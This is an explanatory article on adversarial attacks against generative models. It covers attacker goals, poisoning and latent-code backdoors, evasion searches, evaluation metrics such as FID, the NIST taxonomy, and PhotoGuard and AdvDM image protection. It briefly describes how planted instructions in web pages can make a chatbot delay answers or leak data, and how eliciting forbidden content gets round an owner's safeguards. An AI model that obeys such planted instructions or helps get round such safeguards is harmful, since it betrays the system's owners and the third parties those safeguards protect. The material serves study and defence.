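# What attackers aim for when they break a generative model: worse outputs, chosen outputs and unrelated outputs

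## What is a generative model, and what does it mean to break one?

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new samples resembling its training data. The samples may be photographs of people who do not exist, videos, paragraphs of text or protein structures. A classifier instead assigns existing data to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "gibbon". Researchers first designed most of the standard machine-learning attacks to target classifiers, and later studied attacks on generative models. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) reviewed this work in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* and knew of no earlier survey devoted to it.

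The survey covers two families of generative model, GANs and VAEs, and sorts attackers by what they want. Some want to steal information from a model, and others want to break it. A broken model may produce worse outputs, outputs the attacker chose in advance, or outputs unrelated to what the user should have received.

To say that a model is broken, one needs an account of what it does when it works. Sun and colleagues write the aim of training as two approximations in a row:

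$$P_{generated} \approx P_{train} \approx P_{real}$$

Each $P$ is a probability distribution, which specifies what samples occur and how often. $P_{real}$ describes the real data, such as all photographs of human faces. $P_{train}$ describes the finite set of photographs that the developers collected, and $P_{generated}$ describes what the trained model produces. The model's data domain is the content that has more than negligible probability under $P_{real}$. A face generator's domain includes any plausible face but not a shoe.

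### How four families of model produce a sample

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$, known as the latent code, and turns it into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

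$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real samples a high probability of being real, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated samples a low one. Training alternates between updating $D$ to raise the sum and updating $G$ to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They proved that, if the networks could represent any function, the game would have a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. The proof does not cover real networks, which are more limited. After training, the developer can discard the discriminator. Producing a sample takes one new latent code and one pass through the generator.

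*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which also ends in a network that turns a latent code into a sample, but learns by compressing and reconstructing its training images. An encoder maps each image to a Gaussian distribution over latent codes. Training draws one code from this distribution, and a decoder turns it back into an image. The loss function, which training minimises, combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian. The second term makes generation possible because it keeps the codes of real images in the region from which users will later draw random codes. A user can then feed a random code to the decoder to generate an image, or pass an existing image through the encoder and decoder to get a reconstruction.

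Diffusion models start from noise. Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, list image and video generation, protein and material synthesis and weather forecasting among their uses. The standard formulation comes from Ho and colleagues' *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training first corrupts each real sample over many small steps. In the notation of *Diffused Task-Agnostic Milestone Planner* (2023), step $n$ is

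$$q(x^{n+1} \mid x^n) = \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{1-\beta_n}\,x^n,\; \beta_n I\right)$$

so each step shrinks the sample slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_n$, until only white noise remains. A network then learns to predict the noise in a corrupted sample. To generate, the user draws pure noise and applies the network again and again. Each pass removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise, except the last pass, which adds none, as *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) explains in its account of Ho and colleagues' method. The starting noise does roughly the job that the latent code does in a GAN. In text-to-image systems a written prompt steers the denoising as well.

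A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical course of training. The model first learns to predict the next token on a large volume of internet text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of high-quality example answers and finally adjust it with reinforcement learning based on human preferences. The user steers the output through a prompt rather than a latent code, and application developers often add their own instructions before the prompt.

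### Where an attacker can interfere

During training, an attacker may be able to access the training data, the loss function or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Once the model is in use, attackers usually go through its input, which may be the latent code of a GAN or VAE, the starting noise of a diffusion model, the image given to a VAE's encoder, or the prompt.

Poisoning is an attack on training. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018) grade poisoning attacks by how much access the attacker has. An attacker who cannot see the existing training data may still inject new samples into it. One with full access to the data can also alter the existing samples. An attacker who controls the learning algorithm can change how the model learns, and defenses against this are very difficult to design. Sun and colleagues grade attacks on generative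 models in the same way, and Vassilev and colleagues add attacks that change the model's weights directly.

An attacker can plausibly get such access. Developers of large generative models collect data from across the internet, and dataset publishers sometimes distribute only a list of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Many developers also build on models that somebody else trained, so an attacker can publish a poisoned model and wait for others to use it.

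Poisoning can damage either of the two approximations that training aims for. Poisoned data move $P_{train}$ away from $P_{real}$. The learning algorithm may then work flawlessly and still produce a bad model, because the optimum in Goodfellow and colleagues' proof reproduces whatever distribution the training samples come from. Sun and colleagues expected injected samples to have this effect on generative models, though in 2021 they could find no study that had tried it. Corrupting the loss function or altering the weights instead moves $P_{generated}$ away from $P_{train}$, which can happen even when the data are clean.

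A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For a model that takes images as input, the trigger might be a small square of coloured pixels in one corner. A GAN's generator receives no image, so Salem and colleagues, whose attack Sun and colleagues describe, put the trigger in the latent code. They set its last entry to a value such as −100, which a random draw from the usual distribution would practically never contain. A well-made backdoored model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. The attack requires someone to present the trigger to the finished model, as well as tampering with its training.

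Evasion leaves the weights unchanged. The attacker searches for an input, called an adversarial example, on which the trained model gives a bad output. Both approximations can hold throughout, because they describe the model's behaviour over inputs drawn at random and the attacker does not draw at random. Sun and colleagues write the search as the minimisation of a loss with two terms:

$$L_{evasion} = L_{adv} + \lambda L_{reg}$$

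$L_{adv}$ measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker has a target image $x_{target}$, it is the distance between that image and $f_{gen}(z)$, the generator's output for the code $z$. $L_{reg}$ keeps the input within the attacker's chosen limits, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. For an image input, a common limit is that the change should be hard to see. A latent code has no appearance, so its limit is statistical, and the code should resemble a draw from the usual distribution. A defender can test for this before passing the code to the generator.

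The search goes fastest when the attacker can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each entry of the input. This requires access to the model's weights, and an attacker who has it is called a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, typically by sending queries to a service. Vassilev and colleagues also count knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access, while Sun and colleagues treat it as optional. Sun and colleagues add a "partial black-box" attacker, who lacks the weights but has more than the outputs, for example the latent code. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has its weights, so white-box access is realistic for many generative models.

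### Breaking a model and stealing from it

Sun and colleagues recognise two goals. The first is to break the model, which is an attack on its integrity. They say a model has integrity when its training and use run undisturbed and its output is normal. The second is to steal confidential information, for example by finding out whether a certain record was in the training set or by copying the model. These privacy attacks target confidentiality and can succeed without changing any output.

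Under the goal of breaking the model, the survey names three possible results. For a face generator they would look as follows:

- The intended output at low quality. The user still gets the face that the model would otherwise have produced, but with blur, noise or missing features.
- A sample that the attacker fixed in advance (the survey's term is "presupposed samples"). It may lie inside the data domain, such as the face of a specific other person, or outside it, such as a shoe.
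- Any output unlike the original one. The attacker has no particular replacement in mind and is content with whatever comes out, provided that it is not close to the intended face.

The classification separates results from methods, and the survey treats poisoning and evasion as two ways of reaching the first goal as a whole. Its table of goals lists evasion against generators, decoders and encoders, and poisoning against datasets. The table does not show which of the three results each attack produces, so readers have to check the individual attacks to find out whether, for example, evasion can force an output outside the domain. The table lists the discriminator of a GAN only as a target for theft, which makes sense because the discriminator plays no part in generation after training.

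Sun and colleagues define the three results in a sentence or two and set no thresholds, so how blurred a face must be to count as low quality, or how different to count as another face, depends on the measure chosen. The scheme also predates the wide use of diffusion models and chatbots. Much of the literature on diffusion models treats them as the attacker's tool, so it helps to check first whether the model is the target. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, distinguishes six roles that a diffusion model can play in an attack, and the model is the target in only one of them. For generative AI in general, Vassilev and colleagues list misuse enablement, a goal with no counterpart in the 2021 scheme, in which the attacker circumvents the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs. Such an output may be fluent, accurate and exactly what the user asked for.

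### Why the goals of attacks on classifiers do not carry over unchanged

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gives an older list of attackers' goals, for classifiers, ordered by the kind of error the attacker wants. The mildest goal is to lower the classifier's confidence in its answer. Next comes misclassification, where any wrong label will do, and then targeted misclassification, where the attacker wants a specific wrong label. In the fourth, source/target misclassification, the attacker must also start from a given input. For example, an image of one digit must be classified as another chosen digit, whereas plain targeted misclassification could use a meaningless pattern of speckles. The list covers only attacks on finished classifiers, not tampering with training.

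All four goals depend on the label. A classifier's input has a correct label, and its output is a label with a confidence score, so an observer can check whether each attempt succeeded. Papernot and colleagues could therefore report that their method made a classifier label handwritten digits as any digit they chose with 97.10% success, while altering 4.02% of the input features on average. A generator outputs data, and no one face is the correct output for a given random latent code. Correctness applies mainly to the distribution, that is, to whether the faces as a group resemble real ones in kind and variety. To call a single output wrong, an observer needs something to compare it with, and the natural candidate is what the unattacked model would have produced for the same request.

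The classifier goals do have relatives among the three results, but each changes on the way.

| Goal against a classifier | Nearest result against a generator | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | Intended output at lower quality | The classifier outputs its own confidence score. An image from a generator carries no score of its quality. |
| Any wrong label | Any output unlike the intended one | Two labels are the same or different. Two images differ by degree. |
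| A chosen wrong label | A sample fixed in advance | The list of labels is closed. A target image can lie outside everything the model was meant to produce. |

The last row matters most for what an attacker can hope to do. A digit classifier under attack may label a 3 as an 8, but it cannot output "shoe" because it has no such label. A generator outputs a grid of pixels, and some combination of pixel values forms a picture of a shoe. Whether any input will make the trained network produce that picture is an empirical question.

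The mathematics shifts in the same way. Papernot and colleagues look for the smallest change $\delta_X$ to an input $X$ that satisfies the equality $F(X + \delta_X) = Y^*$, where $F$ is the classifier and $Y^*$ is the output the attacker wants. In an attack on a generator, the attacker instead minimizes a distance to $x_{target}$. That distance rarely reaches zero, so success depends on how small it must be to count as close enough.

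Some generative models are more like classifiers. A conditional generator takes a label along with the latent code, so if the user asks for a cat and gets a dog, the output is wrong in much the same way as a misclassification. Sun and colleagues consider a defender who uses this to check the model, picking a random label and expecting the sample to match. A text prompt also sets a standard, but a looser one, since many different images satisfy "a cat on a sofa". When a VAE reconstructs an image, the original image is the standard. The standard is weakest for a plain GAN with a random latent code, where nothing in the picture shows that an attacker has swapped one ordinary face for another.

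## How can the attacker's goals be told apart and measured?

### Criteria for a single output

Sun and colleagues state the three results in words, and anyone who tests an attack has to turn them into criteria that an output either meets or fails. Six quantities are enough. Write $y_0$ for the intended output and $y'$ for the output under attack. Let $d$ be a distance between two outputs, $q$ a score of an output's quality, and $t$ the target, if the attacker has chosen one. The last quantity is $p_{real}$, the density of the real data, which is high where real samples are common and close to zero where they hardly ever occur. The criteria are then:

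- The intended output at lower quality: $d(y', y_0) \le a$ and $q(y') \le q(y_0) - m$. The output is still recognisably the same thing, but its quality has dropped by at least $m$.
- A chosen target: $d(y', t) \le \varepsilon$. The target lies inside the data domain if $p_{real}(t) \ge \tau$ and outside it otherwise.
- Any output unlike the intended one: $d(y', y_0) > b$, with no target $t$.

The constants $a$, $b$, $m$, $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ are the thresholds that the survey leaves unspecified. The choice of $d$ matters as much. If $d$ compares images pixel by pixel, moving a face slightly to the left can produce a large distance even though a person sees the same picture. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy of attacks on classifiers and on systems that label every pixel of an image, discusses the same problem for changes to an input. It lists measures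 based on rotations and translations as alternatives to the usual pixel norms.

There may also be no single intended output $y_0$. A diffusion model starts from fresh noise, so two runs on the same prompt give different pictures even without an attack. The evaluator can fix the random draws so that $y_0$ is a single picture, or compare many attacked outputs with many unattacked ones. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) avoided most of this difficulty in their attacks on VAEs by using the mean of the encoder's distribution as the latent code instead of drawing a code at random, so the same image always gave the same reconstruction.

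A target may also be a whole set of outputs. Kos and colleagues write a targeted attack as a search for an altered input image $x^*$:

$$\arg\min_{x^*} L(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{ORACLE}(G(x^*)) = y_t$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $L$ measures how visible the alteration is, and $G$ encodes and decodes the image. The oracle is anything that reliably recognises the class $y_t$, so if the attacker wants a zero, any picture of a zero counts. In practice it may be a classifier the attacker has trained. An attacker who needs only one success can look at the candidates and pick the best.

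### A worked example

Suppose the real data are single numbers, half drawn from a normal distribution centred at −2 and half from one centred at +2, both with standard deviation 0.5. At either centre the density is ½ × 1/(0.5√(2π)) ≈ 0.399, because the other distribution contributes practically nothing there. For the outputs in the table below, the density is 0.399 × exp(−u²/0.5), where u is the distance to the nearer centre. An output of 3.2 has u = 1.2, which gives 0.399 × exp(−2.88) ≈ 0.022. An output of 10 has u = 8, which gives 0.399 × exp(−128) ≈ 10⁻⁵⁶.

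Let the intended output be 2.0.

| Output | Distance from 2.0 | Density of real data | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.40 | The intended output |
| 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.022 | A poor sample of the same kind |
| −2.0 | 4 | 0.40 | A good sample of the other kind, inside the domain |
| 10 | 8 | 10⁻⁵⁶ | Outside the domain |

Density alone can't detect the change from 2.0 to −2.0, because both values are equally typical of the data. Distance can detect it but doesn't show whether an output has left the domain. An output of 0 is closer to 2.0 than −2.0 is, yet it falls in the gap between the two groups, where the density is only about 0.0003.

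Whether 3.2 counts as low quality or outside the domain depends on the threshold τ. It is inside the domain but poor when τ = 0.001, and outside when τ = 0.05, although that higher threshold also excludes about 4% of the real data. In this example, "low quality" and "outside the domain" are therefore ranges on the same scale, and the evaluator chooses the boundary between them.

Nobody can compute the probability density of a photograph. A GAN learns the distribution only implicitly, so it doesn't provide a value of $p$ for a given picture. Evaluators have to use a classifier, the distance to known real images, or human judgement instead.

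Even someone who knew the density perfectly could not tell from the output alone whether an attacker had intended that specific output. Suppose a model should have produced 2.0 but produced −2.0. An attacker might have chosen −2.0 in advance and searched for an input that produces it. Another might have wanted any output far from 2.0 and reached −2.0 by chance, or there might have been no attacker, only a bug. The distance and the density are the same in all three cases.

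Repeated outputs can give indirect evidence of the attacker's goal. A random draw from the real data has a probability of about 0.008 of landing within 0.01 of −2.0, so the probability of ten such outputs in a row is about 10⁻²¹. That rules out ordinary variation, but a faulty generator that has collapsed onto a single output would give the same result. Researchers avoid this problem by writing down the target before they run the attack.

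### Criteria for a poisoned model

Comparing outputs one by one works for evasion, where the weights stay the same. It often fails for poisoning. If a developer trains a GAN twice on the same clean data from different random starting weights, the same latent code will usually produce two different faces. A difference between $G(z)$ from a clean model and $G'(z)$ from a poisoned one therefore proves little. The criterion has to hold on average over the inputs that users would normally supply:

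$$\mathbb{E}_z[q(G'(z))] \le \mathbb{E}_z[q(G(z))] - m$$

Measuring a backdoor requires two averages. One is taken over inputs that contain the trigger and measures fidelity, which is how closely the outputs match the attacker's target. The other is taken over ordinary inputs and measures stealth, which is how closely the model behaves like a clean one. A single average over all inputs would hide the attack. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger and the trigger moves the output by 4 units, that average moves by 0.0004 units.

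Vassilev and colleagues also define targeted poisoning, which changes the model's behaviour on a few specific inputs without a trigger. The evaluator has to test those inputs, but a defender does not know which they are.

Evasion attacks also differ in how widely they work. Assion and colleagues distinguish perturbations made for one image, perturbations that work throughout a certain context, such as snowy roads, and universal perturbations that work on a significant part of all data. An attack that succeeds on one chosen image may be a weak or a strong result, depending on which of these the attacker needed.

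### What the Inception Score and FID measure

Researchers usually judge the quality of image generators with two scores, and both rely on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The Inception Score is

$$IS = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\right)\right]\right)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's set of label probabilities for one generated image $x$, $p(y)$ is the average of these over all generated images, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first is from the second. The score is high if the classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover many labels. It runs from 1 to the number of classes, as *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023) explains.

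This formula doesn't use the real data. If a classifier labels each number in the earlier two-group example "left" or "right", a faithful generator scores about 2, the maximum. So does a generator that alternates between −10 and 10, although neither value is near the data. A generator that produces only −2 and 2 also scores 2, despite having no variety within each group. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) lists this last weakness and notes that the score is less reliable for content far from the ImageNet categories and needs many samples to be stable. Images that are easy to classify but visibly flawed may also score highly.

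The score is also distorted when the groups are unequal, because it does not account for how common each label is in the real data, as *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) points out. If 90% of the real numbers were on the left, a faithful generator would score about 1.38. An attacker who poisoned it into producing both groups equally often would raise the score to 2. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) concludes that the score gives no useful guidance for comparing models.

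The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced, does use real images. The evaluator passes real and generated images through the Inception network and records its internal features, which are numbers describing each image. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$FID = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

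The subscripts stand for real and generated, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower FID is better. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) describes FID as better than the Inception Score at measuring similarity to real images.

For single numbers the formula shrinks to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where σ is the standard deviation, and the example data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.06. Treating each number as its own feature shows which attacks FID would register:

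- If an attack adds 1.2 to every output, the distance is 1.2² = 1.44. FID is good at picking up damage of this kind, which affects everything the model produces.
- If a backdoor replaces one output in a thousand with 10, the distance is only about 0.0006. If the trigger never occurs in the test inputs, the distance is zero.
- If an attack flips the sign of every output, so that each request for a 2 yields a −2 and the reverse, the distance is zero. Every output is of the wrong kind, but the collection as a whole has not changed.

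FID also uses only the mean and the covariance. A single normal distribution centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2.06 would score a perfect zero, although it would produce many numbers in the gap where real data hardly occur. Neither score evaluates individual outputs or compares them with the requests that produced them. They are suited to testing whether poisoning has made a model worse overall, but an evaluator needs to check each case to measure redirection to another output.

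### Two success rates

Kos and colleagues provide such a measure for models whose outputs fall into classes. They trained a classifier on the latent codes of their VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with an additional GAN discriminator. To evaluate an attack, the model first reconstructs the altered image, the encoder turns this reconstruction into a new latent code, and the classifier labels that code. The classifier labels the reconstruction rather than the altered image because an altered image can fool the classifier without changing the reconstruction as intended. This extra step improved the classifier's accuracy by 60% on average against the attacks they studied.

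For $N$ attacked images, let $k_i$ be the true class of image $i$, $k'_i$ the class of its reconstruction under attack and $w_i$ the class that the attacker wanted. The two rates are

$$R_{ignore} = \frac{|\{i : k'_i \neq k_i\}|}{N} \qquad R_{target} = \frac{|\{i : k'_i = w_i\}|}{N}$$

where the vertical bars stand for the number of images that meet the condition. The left-hand rate is the share of outputs that no longer belong to the original class, and the right-hand rate is the share that belong to the target class. Kos and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class. Every hit on the target is then also a departure from the original, so the target rate can never exceed the other.

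Suppose an attacker wants ten handwritten digits to come out as 0.

| Original digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output under attack | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

Only the 3 and the 7 keep their class, so eight of the ten outputs change class and the rate ignoring the target is 0.8. Five outputs are zeros, so the target rate is 0.5. The difference of 0.3 comes from the 5, the 8 and the second 4, which turned into digits the attacker had not asked for. These three count as full successes for an attacker who only wanted to spoil the outputs.

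The rate that ignores the target makes weak attacks look stronger than they are. If an attack made the model produce digits at random, nine in ten would differ from the original and only one in ten would match the target. A rate of 0.9 can therefore mean that the attacker has no control over the result. Adding random noise instead helps check whether the attack caused the change at all. When Kos and colleagues added random noise of the same magnitude as the attack to their digit images, the reconstructions did not change significantly.

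Both rates are also limited by the classifier, which must give each output one of ten digit labels. An illegible smudge may count as a changed digit, and a picture of a shoe would still be labeled as a digit. The rates therefore cannot distinguish lower quality from a change of class, or an output inside the domain from one outside it. For faces, which have no natural classes, Kos and colleagues compared the reconstructions with the target image by eye.

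### Where the three results run together

In the number example, if the attacker chose 10 as the target, an output of 10 meets two of the criteria because it matches the target and is far from the intended output. To count each attack only once, an evaluator has to apply the third criterion only when the attacker had no target.

Other attacks aim for a target close to the intended output. Assion and colleagues describe an attack on a driving system that leaves the output unchanged except that the pedestrians disappear. They call this a dynamic target because the output the attacker wants depends on the input. Similarly, a generator that left all pedestrians out of its street scenes would produce sharp, plausible pictures that differ little from the intended ones, even though the attacker had determined the result. Sun and colleagues' second category can include this case only if the target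 may vary with each request.

Failed attacks make the attacker's goal even harder to identify. If an attacker aims for 10 and gets no further than 3.2, the result looks like a poor sample. Similarly, with images, Kos and colleagues report that Tabacof and colleagues, who attacked a VAE's output directly, only managed to make the reconstructions blurrier. Some of Kos and colleagues' own attempts produced implausible images, and attacks aimed at the digit 4 mostly produced something resembling a 5. All of these were targeted attacks, but their outputs alone would classify them as cases of low quality or of an output unlike the intended one. A defender who sees only the outputs will therefore tend to underestimate how many attackers had a target.

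The boundary of the data domain can also be hard to draw. Shoes are clearly outside the domain of a face generator whose training data contain none. But a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others adapt to many uses, is trained on internet data that include faces, shoes, diagrams and most other things people photograph or draw. Hardly any recognisable picture has negligible density in such data, so "outside the domain" is of little use as a category.

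The distinction returns if we replace $p_{real}(y)$ with $p_{real}(y \mid c)$, which measures how probable an output is given the prompt $c$. Pictures of shoes are common on the web, but a shoe is a very improbable answer to a request for a portrait. In the number example, suppose the prompt asks for a number from the right-hand group. The density of −2.0 is about 0.40 over all the data but about 10⁻¹⁴ given this prompt. The same output is inside the domain by one standard and far outside it by the other, so anyone who claims that an attack forced a model "out of its domain" needs to specify which standard they used. For a general-purpose model, the one that takes the prompt into account is usually the informative one. It also makes the two kinds of chosen target more alike, since a clear enough prompt rules out almost everything except what was requested.

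### How NIST divides the attacker's objectives

Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, sorts attacks on generative AI by what they do to the system as a whole. It names four objectives: disrupting availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. Privacy corresponds roughly to Sun and colleagues' goal of stealing information. The other three divide attacks differently from the survey's three results.

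An attack on availability keeps other users from getting timely and consistent access to a model's outputs or functions. Making outputs worse counts if it makes the model useless to its users, and so does delaying outputs that are otherwise fine. For example, an attacker may hide an instruction in a web page that makes a chatbot carry out a long task before it answers, so that the intended answer arrives too late. The 2021 scheme doesn't cover delay, because it is based only on the sample produced.

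An integrity violation makes the system fail at its intended task and produce output that serves the attacker's objective. This definition fits attacks that aim for a chosen output better than those that aim for an unrelated output with no specific target. The latter could count as integrity violations if any error serves the attacker, or as a loss of availability if errors are so frequent that people cannot use the model. Sun and colleagues use "integrity" more broadly, for every attack that breaks a model.

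Vassilev and colleagues also observe that attackers can use one technique for several goals. An attacker who plants instructions in material that a model will read may want to disable a function, falsify a summary or extract private data. As with the output of −2.0, the technique alone is not enough to identify the goal.

Eliciting forbidden content counts as misuse because it defeats the wishes of the system's owner, whose safety training or standing instructions may be there to prevent harm to third parties. The attacker is often the user, whereas in other attacks a user typically asks for one thing and receives something worse or different. The attack would still count as a change under the formal criteria, since the unattacked model would have refused, and a refusal is very different from a full answer. However, the answer might well score higher than the refusal on a measure of quality.

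## How can an attacker make the intended output worse?

An attacker who wants only a worse version of the intended output must lower its quality while keeping it recognisably the same. The range of changes that achieve this is narrow. Many of the attacks below change the output too little for the user to lose anything, or so much that it becomes a different output.

### A latent attack that hardly changes the output

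In their 2021 survey, Sun and colleagues describe an attack on VAEs whose result would fit this category. The attacker moves the latent code far from the original one, while the decoder still produces an image mathematically similar to the original. A human viewer would generally find some features missing.

The attack comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*. (The first author is Chengjin Sun; Hui Sun led the survey.) A standard adversarial example changes the input slightly and the output a lot. This attack reverses that, so the input changes a lot and the output hardly at all. In the version that searches the latent space, the attacker minimises

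$$L_z = \|d(e(d(z))) - d(e(x_{ori}))\| + \lambda \max(0,\ \varepsilon - \|z - e(x_{ori})\|)$$

where $e$ is the encoder, $d$ the decoder and $x_{ori}$ the original image. The decoder turns the code $z$ into an image $d(z)$, which then goes through the whole VAE. The first term keeps the resulting reconstruction close to the normal one. The second is positive while $z$ lies less than $\varepsilon$ from the original code, so it pushes the code outwards until it reaches that distance. The survey's version of the formula puts the code straight into the encoder, which takes images, so the inner decoding step seems to have dropped out.

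Chengjin Sun and colleagues measured the changes as root mean squared differences between pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. For handwritten digits, the latent version of the attack produced input images that differed from the originals by 0.213 on average, while the reconstructions differed by 0.095. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were 0.247 and 0.042. The attack changed the output by about as much as the VAEs' ordinary reconstruction errors, which were 0.099 for the digits and 0.036 for the house numbers.

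For faces, the attackers altered the image directly. The inputs changed by 0.308 and the reconstructions by only 0.029. Two face-recognition programs still matched the reconstructions to the same person. FaceNet gave an average distance of 0.453 (below 1.2 is a match), and Insightface gave a similarity of 0.878 (above 0.6 is a match). The same idea worked on StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts its latent code into an intermediate code controlling the style of the face. During the search, the face turned into a different person and then changed back, because the attackers began with a large $\lambda$ and later reduced it.

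These results do not support the survey's claim that features go missing. The original paper uses "missing feature" to mean a feature that an ideal model would use but the actual model ignores. An attacker can change such a feature without affecting the output. The survey's claim may come from reading the phrase as a description of the images.

The attack therefore meets only half of the criterion, because the output stays close to the intended one but shows no measured loss of quality. It can still do harm, since autoencoders are also used to compress images and a recipient could get a clean digit when the sender had transmitted meaningless noise. Tabacof and colleagues' blurred reconstructions fit the category better, although they came from failed attempts to reach a target.

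The usual defence for VAEs, making them smoother, does not help against this attack because the VAE already responds too little to a large change in the input. Hui Sun and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Developers can penalise large gradients between the input and the reconstruction during training, or penalise statistical dependence among the entries of the latent code. Both methods aim to stop small input changes from causing large output changes.

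### Small changes to a picture that spoil an edit

Attacks that worsen a diffusion model's output can also protect pictures. Someone who worries that a stranger will edit their photograph with a diffusion model can add a perturbation, too faint to notice, to make such edits fail before posting it online. Technically, the person posting the photograph is the attacker and the stranger's model is the target.

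Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) called this "immunizing" an image in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, and their method became known as PhotoGuard. They worked with latent diffusion models, the best known of which is Stable Diffusion. In these models, an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ first compresses the image into a latent representation. The model then denoises this representation rather than the pixels, guided by the prompt, and a decoder turns the result back into an image.

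The simpler of their two methods attacks the encoder. It searches for the perturbation

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{targ}\|_2^2$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $z_{targ}$ may be the latent representation of a plain grey image. To the denoising network the photograph then looks much like the grey image, so the edit has little to build on. The limit $\epsilon$ was 16/255, which means that no colour value could change by more than 16 of its 255 steps. The search took 200 rounds. In each round, the program moved the colour values by 2/255 in the direction that reduced the distance, and cut back any that had passed the limit.

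The second method attacks the whole diffusion process. It replaces the encoder in the formula with the complete model $f$ and adjusts the perturbation to make the final output match a grey image or random noise. This requires gradients through every denoising step, and computing them needed more than the 40 gigabytes of memory on the researchers' graphics card. They therefore computed gradients through only a few steps, and the perturbations still worked.

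In one example, an editor starts with a photograph of two men watching tennis and asks for "two men in a wedding". After the encoder attack, the output still shows the men in wedding suits, but with visible flaws. After the diffusion attack, the suits don't appear because the perturbation also cancels the effect of the prompt.

Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected photographs with edits of the same photographs without protection. For each edit, they found a random seed that gave a realistic result on the unprotected photograph and reused it on the protected one, so each attacked output can be compared with a single intended output. The FID between the two sets of edits was 130.6 for the encoder attack and 167.6 for the diffusion attack, compared with 82.57 for random noise of the same strength. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.58 for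 the encoder attack, 0.50 for the diffusion attack and 0.75 for the noise.

These scores measure how different the edits are, and a high FID could come from flawed pictures or from good pictures of something else, so the evidence that quality suffered comes mainly from looking at the pictures. Sixty images are also very few for FID. Even the edits made after adding random noise, which the researchers describe as almost identical to the originals, scored 82.57. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

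### Raising the model's own training loss

AdvDM, from Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, protects paintings from imitation and needs no target image. Its perturbation aims to make the painting improbable under the model's own distribution, $p_\theta(x+\delta)$. The researchers cannot compute this probability, so they instead maximise the loss $\mathcal{L}_{DM}$ that the model's training minimises:

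$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{DM}(x+\delta,\theta)\right]$$

This loss is high when the network predicts the added noise badly. It is averaged over all the ways of adding noise to the picture. In each of 40 rounds, the program picks one of these ways at random, computes the gradient and changes the colour values by 1/255, keeping the total change within 8/255.

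Liang and colleagues tested the method on textual inversion, a technique that learns a new "word" from a few pictures. The word is a vector that represents the object or style in the pictures, and the user can put it in a prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, so this is still evasion by the definitions used here, even though the imitator trains the vector. They learned one word from each group of five photographs and generated 50 images with it. For photographs of aeroplanes, the method raised the FID between the generated images and the training images from 39.22 to 169.67.

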